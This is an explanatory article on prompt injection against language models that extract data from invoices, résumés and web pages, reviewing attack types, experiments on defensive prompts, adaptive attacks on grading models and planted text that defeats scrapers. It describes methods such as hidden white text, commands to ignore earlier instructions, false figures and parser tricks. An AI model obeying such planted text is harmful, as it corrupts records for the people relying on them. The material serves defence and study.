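# Adversarial Manipulation of Information Extraction by Language Models: Attacks Through Document Content and Defences Against Them

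## How language models extract data from documents, and where a document can interfere

Information extraction turns free text into set fields, such as a name, an amount, a skill or a label. Many organisations now do this with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. They use LLMs because a single model can process résumés, contracts and web pages with only a written instruction. The people who write those documents often have a stake in the result, such as an applicant who wants a high score or a supplier who wants to be paid, and what they put in a file can change what the model enters in the fields. Security researchers study much of this problem as prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model does what the writer of that text wants instead of the user's task.

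### The path of an invoice

Suppose a joinery firm sends a housing association a two-page PDF invoice for work on a flat, with invoice number 2207 and a total due of €4,180. The association's system first passes the PDF to a parser, software that turns a file (PDF, Word, HTML) into the text a model receives. A PDF mostly holds instructions for drawing characters at positions on a page, so the parser has to work out which characters make up a word and which number belongs to which table row. Some systems skip this step and send the whole file to the model's provider, as *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) did to test extraction from PDFs. The provider's service then determines how the pages reach the model.

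The system next joins the parsed text to an instruction that the association wrote once, for all its invoices. The instruction contains a schema, the list of fields, with permitted types and values, that the output must follow. Here the schema asks for a supplier, an invoice number, a total, a currency and a type of work, which must be either "repair" or "improvement". The extraction model, the language model that reads all this, returns a short record in JSON, a plain-text format for named values:

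`{"supplier": "Alder Joinery", "invoice_number": "2207", "total": 4180.00, "currency": "EUR", "work_type": "repair"}`

A final program checks that the record fits the schema and writes it to the payments database. The association automatically pays for work labelled as repairs and sends work labelled as improvements to a surveyor for approval, so this one label determines whether a person looks at the file.

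### One stream of text

Extraction computes ŷ = f(x, d), where f is the extraction model, x is the instruction with its schema, d is the document's parsed text, and ŷ is the extracted record, an estimate of the true record y.

This notation has separate slots for x and d, but the usual model takes a single string. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that string as x ⊕ d (in this section's letters), where ⊕ means joining two strings end to end. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats until the record is complete. Nothing in this procedure limits which tokens can act as instructions. David C makes the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber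 Security Centre, writing that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only the next token.

Chat models receive labels with their input, such as "system" for the developer's text and "user" for the rest. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes these labels as conventions. Training affects how much weight a model gives them, but the architecture does not keep the labelled texts separate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters (marks around the document) and written warnings as helpful but not a hard boundary.

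How far a given model keeps the two apart is something one can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, take a short extra question, the probe p, and place it once in the instruction and once in the data. Their separation score is the average difference between the two resulting distributions of outputs:

sep(f) = E[ D( f(x, p + d), f(x + p, d) ) ]

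D is any measure of how different two distributions are, and E is the average over many tasks, documents and probes. If a model joins its two arguments, both placements produce the same string, so the score is zero.

The practical version of the definition uses 9,160 test cases in which answering the probe almost always produces one particular word. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage also asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to judge. The practical score counts only the cases where the model answers the probe when it is in the instruction, and gives the share of them in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A better prompt raised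 the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test cases, and even with that prompt it answered hundreds of probes that it should have left alone. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are more dated than the definition.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes experimental models that keep system text, user text and the response in separate streams rather than a single sequence. The models are small by current standards, at four and seven billion parameters. The paper reports more resistance to injection without any security training.

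### Where the name came from

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was told to translate a text and instead followed an instruction inside it. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. A program vulnerable to SQL injection builds a database query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can change the query by typing fragments of query language. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text is never treated as a command. Willison wanted a language model that likewise took instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible"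 on the current architecture, and David C still doubts that a complete fix will be found.

In Goodside's examples, the user typed the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the system plants text where the system will later fetch it. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. Extraction systems are ordinarily exposed to this kind of attack because they read documents written by other people.

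Later in 2023, Liu and colleagues formally defined prompt injection and benchmarked five attacks and ten defences on ten models and seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. Their running example was a résumé screener. Among the 2023 models they tested, larger ones tended to be easier to hijack (the correlation between size and attack success was 0.63), and none of the ten defences was sufficient.

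### Four kinds of interference

Suppose the joiner would like more than €4,180, or would like the money without a surveyor's visit.

The joiner could add a sentence to the invoice telling the software to record a higher total. This is instruction injection, and it turns the document d into d′ = d ⊕ a, where a is the command. *LTBD* (2026), a recent proposal for a defence, states that the added text should remain "data rather than authority". The sentence may also be hidden text, which a parser reads but a person does not see. Liu and colleagues mention white letters on a white background, which show up once software converts the PDF to text. A command need not be hostile. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email client, built on Microsoft's model Phi-3-medium, that was asked to summarise some messages. One message asked its human recipient to reply to confirm receipt, and the model called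 the function that sends a reply. Many honest invoices contain similar requests.

Data injection adds false information to a document without adding an instruction. The joiner puts a line on the second page, laid out like a summary, that gives the amount payable as €6,180. The model then finds two possible totals and may extract the wrong one. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a similar attack called PoisonedRAG, which targets systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker writes a text that resembles the expected question closely enough for the system to retrieve it and states a false answer clearly enough for the model to repeat it. Perfectly separating x from d would not prevent these attacks, because the instruction asks the model to report what d states. Liu and colleagues define prompt injection as always including an instruction,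 so their benchmark doesn't cover false data alone, although most of the injections that researchers have since found in real résumés contain no instruction.

The joiner can also leave the wording alone and tamper with the file, so that the page displays €4,180 but the parser reads €6,180. This is possible because a PDF can store the shapes it draws separately from the codes for those characters, and the two can differ. In a spreadsheet, a number format can make the displayed value differ from the stored one. The result is extraction divergence, a difference between what a parser passes to the model and what a person sees in the same file. The model may copy its input correctly and still record an amount that differs from the one on the page. A clerk who approves the invoice on screen without comparing it with the record will not notice the difference.

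Adversarial wording is meant to change the label a model assigns. Suppose a joiner has replaced sound doors with better ones, which is an improvement, but describes the work throughout the invoice as restoring and making good. The figures are all correct and the invoice contains no instructions, yet the wording may lead the model to label the work "repair". Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, use the established term adversarial examples for inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err; with images, changes too small for the eye to see can be enough. Someone with access to a model's internals can compute which change would affect the output most, whereas the joiner can only guess which phrasing will work. It is hard to say where salesmanship ends and adversarial wording begins, and the same words might mislead a human clerk.

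In practice the kinds mix. Hidden text, for instance, can carry a command or a false amount.

### What a schema can check

In constrained decoding, the provider turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step as the model writes, rules out every token that would break it. If the schema requires a number, the model cannot produce a sentence. This stops an attacker who wants the model to write something else altogether, but a value that fits the schema can still be wrong. €6,180 is as valid a number as €4,180, and "repair" is a permitted label even if the joiner did not repair the doors. Liu and colleagues found the same limit in a defence that rejects any response that is not a valid answer to the task. It fails when the attacker's task has the same form as the user's.

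Even without an attacker, a model can produce valid output that contains wrong values. Ferguson and colleagues gave 35 PDFs to six leading models of late 2025, and 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON. Within those valid records, 72.9% of the fields were correct. This figure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the easier documents were the ones that produced valid output. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. That 12.5% understates how many individual values were right, because the scoring marked down whole nested lists for structural differences even where most of their values were correct. Constrained decoding lowered the overall share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, largely because the providers' systems rejected some schemas outright, including the one for résumés.

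### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can put anything into d but cannot change x, and that the model has not been tampered with. This excludes what Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal call causative attacks, which corrupt a model through its training data.

The joiner therefore controls the entire file, including its fonts and any text that never appears on the page. The joiner usually does not know the instruction, the schema, the parser or the model, or whether anything screens incoming files. Much of that is easy to guess, since any system that reads invoices has to extract a total. A supplier who sends an invoice every month can also see which ones get paid and adjust. An attacker will probably need several tries, which is one reason David C recommends detailed logs. An attack designed with knowledge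 of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that any fair test of a defence must include adaptive attacks and check that the model remains useful for ordinary work. Existing defences did worse by that standard than earlier studies had reported.

The person harmed often never used the system. If the false total goes through, the association loses €2,000, but when a résumé wins an interview by the same means, another applicant loses out. Greshake and colleagues describe readers who trust a false summary of someone else's document because it sounds confident. The sender of a document is not always the attacker, either. They also describe a trick in which a person copies text from a website and pastes it into a chatbot, along with a command that the site's owner slipped into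 it. An honest supplier could pick up a stranger's text in much the same way.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the output changes to what the attacker wanted. If researchers alter 200 invoices so that each should yield a total €2,000 too high, and 30 records show that total, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. Records with other errors do not count, although they still leave the association with bad data. For labels, researchers also need a baseline. If the model already labels 4% of improvements as repairs, and manipulated wording raises this to 6%, the wording accounts for two percentage points.

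Studies define attack success differently, which affects the results they report. For their strongest attack, averaged over all models and tasks, Liu and colleagues report 0.62 on one measure and 0.78 on another. The lower figure comes from comparing the model's output with the correct answer to the attacker's task, so a model that follows the attacker's instructions but makes a mistake counts as a partial failure of the attack. The higher figure comes from comparing the output with the same model's response when given the attacker's task directly.

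Evaluating a detector requires two further measures, precision and recall. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive, 10 of them altered, and a detector flags 20, of which 8 are altered. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, is 8/20, or 40%. Recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, is 8/10, or 80%. Because attacks are rare, most of the alarms were false even though the detector flagged only 12 of the 990 clean invoices, about 1.2%. With one altered invoice in 1,000 and the same error rates, precision would fall to about 6%.

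### Families of defence

*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, divides them into two kinds. Prevention aims to keep the model on its task despite an injection, and detection aims to tell whether the input contains one. Extraction systems can also apply defences before and after the model runs.

Prompt-based defences warn the model about commands in the document, put marks around the document or repeat the task after it. Training-based defences adjust the model to give document text less authority. Input sanitisation removes, normalises or rebuilds document content before the model reads it. Detectors look for signs of an attack, such as improbable strings of text or a model that stops following a simple test instruction once it is given the document. A source check tests whether a passage in the document supports an extracted value. Redundant extraction obtains the same value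 more than once, using different models, readings or sources, and compares the results. Limits on consequences are fixed rules outside the model that restrict which actions a record can trigger, such as a ban on automatic payment above the price in the purchase order.

How well each defence works depends on the interference. A warning about commands does not help when the joiner has planted only a number, and a source check will pass the €6,180 because it appears on page two. Comparing that figure with the purchase order can expose it, because the joiner did not write the purchase order and it still gives the agreed price.

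## Instructions planted in test résumés: Indeed's experiment on prompts and warnings

Prompt-based defences are the easiest to try, because a developer only has to edit the text that goes to the model. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy compared a dozen such prompts on a task much like the invoice example. Both work for Indeed, an online job marketplace that was considering using language models to judge how well résumés match employers' requirements. They had also found commands addressed to AI systems in real résumés on the site, always in very small white type.

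### The labelling task

The model receives a job description, a list of criteria for the job and a résumé. It labels each criterion from 0 to 4 according to how strongly the résumé supports it. A 0 means that the résumé neither states nor implies that the applicant meets the criterion. For example, if a warehouse job calls for a forklift licence and the résumé mentions only office work, the correct label is 0, though the applicant would prefer a higher one.

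Akdemir and Levy therefore measured attacks by counting 0 labels. They collected 1,564 pairs of a job and an applicant, each with at least one 0 label in a trial run, so that an attack always had something to change. All the reported experiments use the same 50 pairs, which have 485 criteria in total.

Akdemir and Levy used Google's Gemini 2.5 to draft ten texts to plant, then revised them. Nearly all asked for high ratings. Two imitated technical messages, one claimed that the chief executive had already chosen the applicant, one threatened the model with termination, and several appealed to pity. Each test inserted one text into every résumé, between the work history and the education, where it appeared three times in a row under its own heading.

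The five models came from OpenAI. Three belong to one family (gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano), and two, o3-mini and o4-mini, generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Ten texts, five models, twelve prompting strategies and two output formats make 1,200 experiments. In each, the model labelled the 485 criteria once from the original résumés and once from the altered ones, and the attack succeeded if the share of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount. The test statistic is

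z = (p₀ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/485)

where p₀ is the share of 0 labels on the original résumés, p₁ the share on the altered ones, and p̄ the average of the two. A z above 1.645 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a fall this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the planted text had no effect.

By this measure, attacks succeeded in 0.8% of the experiments on o4-mini, 9.6% on gpt-4.1, 20.8% on o3-mini, 48.7% on gpt-4.1-nano and 52.1% on gpt-4.1-mini. These are averages over all the prompts, most of which contained a defence. Without any defence, and in the plain output format, all ten texts succeeded against gpt-4.1-mini. The story about the chief executive succeeded most often, in 46.7% of its tests across all models and prompts. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions, the closest of the ten to what Akdemir and Levy had seen in real résumés, succeeded in 16.7%.

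### The defences one at a time

The table gives the attack success rate for each prompting strategy, averaged over the five models and ten texts.

| Where the résumé sits | Tags | Warning | Plain output | With a field for reporting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | No | None | 50% | 54% |
| User message | No | None | 52% | 34% |
| Tool message | No | None | 54% | 34% |
| Tool message | Yes | None | 48% | 30% |
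| Tool message | Yes | Tool messages are only context | 40% | 24% |
| Tool message | Yes | Tool messages and tagged text are only context | 30% | 14% |
| Tool message | Yes | This résumé contains an attack | 22% | 12% |
| User message | Yes | This résumé contains an attack | 20% | 16% |
| System message | Yes | This résumé contains an attack | 16% | 18% |
| System message | Yes | The same, directly around the résumé | 16% | 18% |
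| Tool message | Yes | The same, directly around the résumé | 12% | 12% |
| User message | Yes | The same, directly around the résumé | 4% | 4% |

The first choice is whether to put the résumé in the system message, the user message or a tool message. Tool messages normally carry the result of a function that the model has asked the application to run. To use one, Indeed's program wrote a request for the résumé as though the model had made it, then supplied the résumé as the result. In the plain format, the success rate was almost the same in all three positions, so moving the résumé made little difference on its own.

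Akdemir and Levy next wrapped the résumé in a pair of tags to mark it as untrusted. They tested tags without a warning only in the tool message, where the attack success rate fell from 54% to 48%. In *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), marking off the résumé with a fence cut attack success to zero without any other filter. However, the screener in that benchmark is a simulated program with a rule against following anything inside the fence, so the zero follows from the rule. Barach acknowledges that the fence would work only partly on a real hosted model.

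Warnings lowered the rate more. A reminder that tool messages are context and can't override the model's instructions brought it down to 40%, and extending the reminder to the tagged text brought it to 30%. For the strongest warning, Akdemir and Levy told the model with every résumé that the applicant was trying to manipulate the result. They included this warning to estimate how much a separate detector might help if it had already caught the attack. They were surprised that it caused no visible problems on unaltered résumés, except with o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer.

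The position of the warning also mattered. In most versions it came at the end of the system message, but in the last three rows of the table it came immediately before and after the résumé. The difference was large for one planted text, which posed as a compulsory test of the system. With the résumé in a user message and the warning in the system message, gpt-4.1-mini's 0 labels fell from 143 to none. When the warning surrounded the résumé, they fell only from 139 to 123. Akdemir and Levy tried the milder warnings only with tool messages, so the table doesn't show how well those warnings would have worked when placed around a résumé in a user message.

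The last defence adds a yes-or-no field to the schema, in which the model reports whether the résumé contains an attempt at manipulation. Across all strategies, this lowered successful attacks from 182 in 600 to 135 in 600. The reduction came entirely from résumés placed in user and tool messages. With the résumé in the system message, successes rose slightly, from 41 to 45 in 150. The field may draw the model's attention to the planted text before it assigns labels, though the study did not test why the field helps.

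The experiment also did not measure how often the model's answer in that field was right, so the field's precision and recall as a detector are unknown. The planted text could also influence the field, since the model that fills it in has read the same text. Akdemir and Levy preferred to neutralise attacks rather than punish applicants. They point out that some applicants may have used a third-party tool that inserted the text without permission.

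### Valid records with false labels

All 1,200 experiments used structured output, OpenAI's form of constrained decoding. Several of the real résumés that Akdemir and Levy found contained instructions to reply with a sentence of praise, which a model cannot do when its output is limited to a list of criteria and numbers.

Injected text could still change the numeric labels. One of the ten texts imitated a system override and demanded a written report that the applicant had mastered every skill. Undefended gpt-4.1 could not write the report, but in the plain format the number of 0 labels it gave fell from 132 to none with the résumé in the system message, and from 140 to none with the résumé in a user message. The resulting records fitted the schema, but they showed at least some support for every criterion for all 50 applicants.

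Structured output did not guarantee a complete set of labels either. Judging by the counts and percentages in the study's appendix, o4-mini returned labels for only about 90% of the criteria on unaltered résumés when the résumé was in a tool message with the strongest warning around it. An employer using that combination would need to run the model again or have a person assess the missing criteria.

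### How much "100% robustness" covers

Akdemir and Levy conclude that "100% robustness" against the attacks they investigated is possible, either with o4-mini and no defensive prompt or with gpt-4.1-mini and the best prompt. The claim about o4-mini doesn't quite match their results, because both successful attacks on that model occurred with undefended prompts. The claim about gpt-4.1-mini is true in the sense that none of the ten texts produced a significant fall, but there could still have been real falls that weren't significant.

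When the original résumés give 135 zeros, the count has to drop by about 23 for the test to register a successful attack. The results for gpt-4.1 with the best prompt suggest that smaller shifts occurred. In the plain format, the ten runs on original résumés gave between 137 and 145 zeros, and the ten on altered résumés gave between 125 and 134. Every planted text lowered the count, and the total fell from 1,415 to 1,308. None of the ten drops was individually significant, so the study records ten failed attacks. The study did not test a harmless insertion, so some of the shift may come from adding any text at all. The test also treats the two runs in each comparison as independent samples, although both label the same criteria. A paired test would probably have detected smaller changes.

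On average, this shift adds about 11 criteria with some support across 50 applicants. That may be enough to matter when an employer is choosing between similar people. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested rankings by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, found that even minimal self-promotional text could change the order. The effect was largest when candidates were similarly qualified and few of them added such text, and it collapsed once many did.

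The study's methods section describes a Bonferroni adjustment, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons (here 1,200), but the published success rates match the unadjusted values. For gpt-4.1, the appendix contains 23 successes without the adjustment and 18 with it. For o4-mini, it contains two without and none with. The unadjusted count is more cautious, because the adjustment makes it harder to call an attack successful and so makes every defence look better. In one run on gpt-4.1-mini, even a drop in zeros from 125 to 76 would have counted as a failed attack after adjustment.

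The study counts only falls in the number of 0 labels, so it would miss other damage, such as an attack that turned every 2 into a 4. In one test of gpt-4.1-nano with the best prompt, the planted text raised the number of zeros from 144 to 315. The labels no longer reflected what the résumés said, but the study counts this as a failed attack because the applicant gained nothing.

The defences can also change labels on unaltered résumés. With the reporting field in place and the résumé in a tool message, adding the tags and the surrounding warning raised gpt-4.1-nano's average on these résumés from about 134 zeros to about 171. The same change raised gpt-4.1's average only from 133 to 139. Akdemir and Levy did not compare the labels with correct ones, so it is unknown whether the extra zeros were mistakes. They call studying the defences' effect on overall quality a crucial next step. They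 also note that all the résumés and planted texts were in English, and that models could be much more vulnerable in other languages.

Finally, nobody rewrote any of the ten texts after seeing which prompts had stopped them, so the study does not include the adaptive attacks that Jia and colleagues consider necessary for a fair test.

### Newer models

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, ran a similar experiment that included OpenAI's GPT-5. The models read 150 pairs of a job and an applicant profile and labelled each a strong match, potential match or no match. An attack counted as successful if the applicant's label rose. The defence was a one-sentence warning telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. Planted commands succeeded in 82.6% of cases against GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and the warning reduced this to 8.4%. Without the warning,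 the rate for GPT-5 mini was 92.3% at its lowest reasoning setting and 20.6% at a high one. Some of these successes may be ordinary variation, since a model can label the same profile differently on a second reading.

The same warning gave much less protection against data injection, in which the planted text was an invented job instead of a command. The attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell only from 99.6% to 85.9%, although on GPT-4o mini it fell from 40% to 1.3%.

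Mu and colleagues also measured how a warning affected applicants who had planted nothing, which Indeed had not done. The share that the model accepted as a strong or potential match fell by more than a quarter, from 46.2% to 33.7%, apparently on the small model Qwen3 8B. It is hard to say how many of the newly rejected applicants deserved to pass, because three human reviewers with hiring experience gave the same label to only 20 of 61 pairs.

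*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) came closer to an adaptive test. Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied models that grade answers, which is a form of labelling. An attacking language model wrote a text, was given its success rate against the grader on 20 items, and revised it over seven rounds. Gros and Gleave ran 18 such searches against each combination of grader, task and prompt layout, then tested the best text from each search on 60 new items. The next table gives the average success rates for one task, in which the grader marked a school maths answer as correct or incorrect and the "answer" was only the attacker's text.

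| Grader | User message | User message, with warning | Tool message | Tool message, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |

Gros and Gleave expected tool messages to help, because OpenAI's published rules for its models give such messages no authority. On this task, tool messages mostly made the results worse. Many of the successful texts claimed that an earlier check had confirmed the answer, and the researchers suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as reliable. Across all three of their tasks, tool placement did measurably worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and better in one. Indeed's finding that placement made no difference, if anything, understates the harm from using tool messages.

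The warning nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in this task, but it did not help when models rated answers from 1 to 10. In that task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time without the warning and 16% with it, while the rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 80% to 89%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also found GPT-5.4 relatively resistant, with instructions planted in scientific papers raising the scores it gave much less than those given by several other models. The 43% in the table is a reason not to rely on such results when an attacker can try repeatedly.

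The rating task also illustrates a benefit of structured output. Its standard program takes the first bracketed rating from the grader's free text, so an attack could succeed by getting the model to quote a 10 before it settled on a 1. Success rates fell, often sharply, when Gros and Gleave repeated their attack searches with a program that took the last rating instead. A schema with one field for the rating would prevent such attacks. Gros and Gleave did not try a warning placed directly around the untrusted text, so Indeed's best defence has not yet been tested against attacks tuned to defeat it.

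## Personal web pages that mislead data scrapers

The owner of a personal web page can plant text to deceive a scraper, a program that collects data from many pages, perhaps to find targets for phishing emails. Job applicants can plant the same kind of text in a résumé, but the employer they deceive has a fair reason to read it. When a scraper targets personal pages, the party running the extraction is the adversary, and low accuracy means that the page's owner has succeeded.

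Owners can also keep scrapers out by blocking them or luring them into decoy pages, as *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) did with programs that look for security holes. But blocking often fails. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), web agents (programs in which a language model does the browsing) often ignore robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and bots get around blocked network addresses by switching to new ones. Such measures can do nothing once the program has the page (*Out of Sight*, 2026), whereas text planted in the page arrives with it.

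### What models extract from unprotected pages

In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024), Liu, Jia and colleagues measured how well ten language models extract personal information and how well countermeasures in a page can prevent it. All four researchers had also worked on the 2023 benchmark of injection attacks that used a résumé screener as its example.

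The study used five datasets. One contained 100 fictional home pages that GPT-4 wrote in styles such as "geeky" and "formal". Three others contained 100 real profiles each, one of celebrities, one of nineteenth-century American physicians and one of computer science professors. The last contained 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to extract eight categories of information: name, email address, phone number, postal address, work experience, education, affiliation and occupation. The court cases covered only three of these.

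An email address or phone number counted as correct only if it matched exactly. For the other fields, Liu and colleagues mainly used the Rouge-1 score, which measures shared words:

Rouge-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model included. If the correct occupation is "civil engineer" and the model answers "senior civil engineer", P is 2/3, R is 1 and the score is 80%.

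The next table compares GPT-4 with three older methods on the fictional pages. Regular expressions are search patterns, such as one that matches characters on either side of an at sign. Keyword search looks for a heading such as "Education" and takes the text below it. Entity recognition, done here with the program spaCy, labels the names of people, places and organisations.

| Field | GPT-4 | Regular expressions | Keyword search | Entity recognition |
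|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 14% | 95% |
| Phone number | 98% | 36% | 17% | 24% |
| Postal address | 86% | 49% | 10% | 18% |
| Name | 100% | 96% | 3% | 93% |
| Work experience | 66% | 20% | 43% | 1% |
| Education | 74% | 15% | 40% | 11% |
| Affiliation | 87% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Occupation | 78% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GPT-4's advantage was largest for affiliation and occupation, where extraction depends on the meaning of the sentence. It had no advantage for email addresses, which follow a fixed pattern. Weaker models did worse, and Meta's small Llama 2 found only 26% of the email addresses.

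Some of the scores on real pages need careful interpretation, because a model that answers "none" when a page has no email address is marked correct. Nineteenth-century physicians had no email, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100% for their email addresses shows only that it did not invent any. Google's text-bison-001 scored 85% on the same pages, presumably because it sometimes invented one. On the professors' pages, which are a better test, Google's Gemini Pro scored 91% for email addresses and 94% for phone numbers, compared with 59% and 63% for regular expressions.

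### Disguises, images and planted text

Many of the professors had already disguised their email addresses. About a third wrote "AT" and "DOT" in place of the symbols, another third put the address behind a link, and 5% replaced part of it with a phrase such as "my last name". GPT-4 still extracted 97% of the addresses in the first group, 100% in the second and 80% in the third.

Liu and colleagues then applied each protection to all the fictional pages. The table gives the share of email addresses that three kinds of scraper extracted correctly.

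| Protection | GPT-4 | Regular expressions | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| "AT" and "DOT" for symbols | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Address behind a link | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Placeholders for the owner's names | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Address as an image | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted text | 0% | 99% | 94% |
| Planted text and placeholders | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Symbol replacement, the common disguise, stops the search pattern and barely affects GPT-4. Images stop every tool that reads only text, but a version of GPT-4 that accepts images read most of them. Its accuracy for phone numbers was lower than GPT-4's on ordinary text (68% against 98%), while its score for occupation was higher (88% against 78%). Gemini's accuracy for email addresses fell from 98% to 71%. (For GPT-4 and email addresses, another table in the study gives 100% instead of 96%.)

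The planted text combines instruction injection with data injection. It states that the details before it are fake, tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and gives a false value for each of the eight fields. Liu and colleagues placed it next to the true details, in the same colour as the background, and made it impossible to select with a mouse. GPT-4's score fell to zero in all eight fields. Eight of the other nine models extracted at most 5% of the email addresses, but Google's Flan-UL2 still extracted 54%. Phone numbers were less well protected, and Google's chat-bison-001 extracted half of them.

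Liu and colleagues tested the command and the false details separately on text-bison-001. The command alone lowered accuracy for email addresses from 93% to 79%, the false details alone lowered it to 36%, and the two together lowered it to zero. For names, the false details alone lowered accuracy only from 98% to 77%. A model that ignored every command in a document would therefore still have trouble with these pages, because it would find two email addresses and have to choose one.

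Planted text does almost nothing against older tools, which do not follow instructions. Liu and colleagues describe the defence as reducing the scraper to these less effective traditional methods. This helps protect a person's occupation, which those methods almost never find. It does not help protect email addresses unless the owner also uses placeholders, because search patterns find addresses as accurately as GPT-4 does. Placeholders inconvenience visitors, who have to reconstruct the address by hand.

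All the tests of planted text used pages written by GPT-4, so they do not show how well the protection works on the more varied pages of real people.

### Stripping the markup

By default, a parser removed tags and style definitions from each page, and the model received only the remaining text. Liu and colleagues call this redundant information filtering, where "redundant" refers to the page's markup. It is unrelated to redundant extraction, in which a system obtains the same value more than once.

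This form of input sanitisation can neutralise some planted text. When Liu and colleagues moved the text into an HTML comment, a note in the page's source that browsers do not display, text-bison-001 scored exactly the same in all eight fields as on unprotected pages. However, the filter does not remove invisible text from the body of the page, because the parser treats it as ordinary text. The filter also discards the colour setting, which shows that the text is invisible to visitors.

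Filtering can also reduce accuracy. GPT-4's score for postal addresses fell from 94% on full pages to 86% on stripped ones, and Liu and colleagues warn that a parser can lose details held in tags it was not set to keep. They report that small models do much better with the filter because long pages overwhelm them, but their own results are more mixed. The small model Vicuna-7B found 97% of email addresses without the filter and 65% with it.

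Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested models that do receive the markup. They built 282 web pages, half clean and half with an instruction in one of eight places in the HTML that visitors do not see. A browser loaded each page, and the model received the full HTML and the visible text with a request for a one-paragraph summary. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instruction on 41 of 140 altered pages (29.3%), and Google's Gemma 9B IT did so on 22 (15.7%).

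| Place of the instruction | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Description tag in the page's head | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

These successes make up both totals, so the other four places, including image descriptions and screen-reader labels, produced none. A filter that kept only the text would probably have removed the description tags, comments and scripts, which account for 31 of Llama's 41 successes and 13 of Gemma's 22, but the transparent text would have remained.

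The figures are weaker evidence about extraction than about summaries. One hidden instruction made a model summarise customer reviews in the voice of a pirate, which a schema would have ruled out. The reviews on that page were also meaningless business jargon, and a clear command may stand out more there than on a normal page.

### Rewording and re-splitting the text

A scraper's operator can also use developers' defences against prompt injection. Liu and colleagues tested seven of them, one at a time, on text-bison-001. The columns for unprotected pages show how much each defence harms extraction when the page contains no injection.

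| Countermeasure | Email, unprotected page | Email, planted text | Phone, unprotected page | Phone, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 93% | 0% | 95% | 1% |
| Rewording | 94% | 18% | 96% | 17% |
| Re-splitting | 48% | 22% | 94% | 20% |
| Quotation marks around the page | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tags around the page | 99% | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| Random string around the page | 99% | 48% | 99% | 36% |
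| Warning to ignore instructions | 99% | 11% | 96% | 9% |
| Task repeated after the page | 99% | 21% | 99% | 12% |

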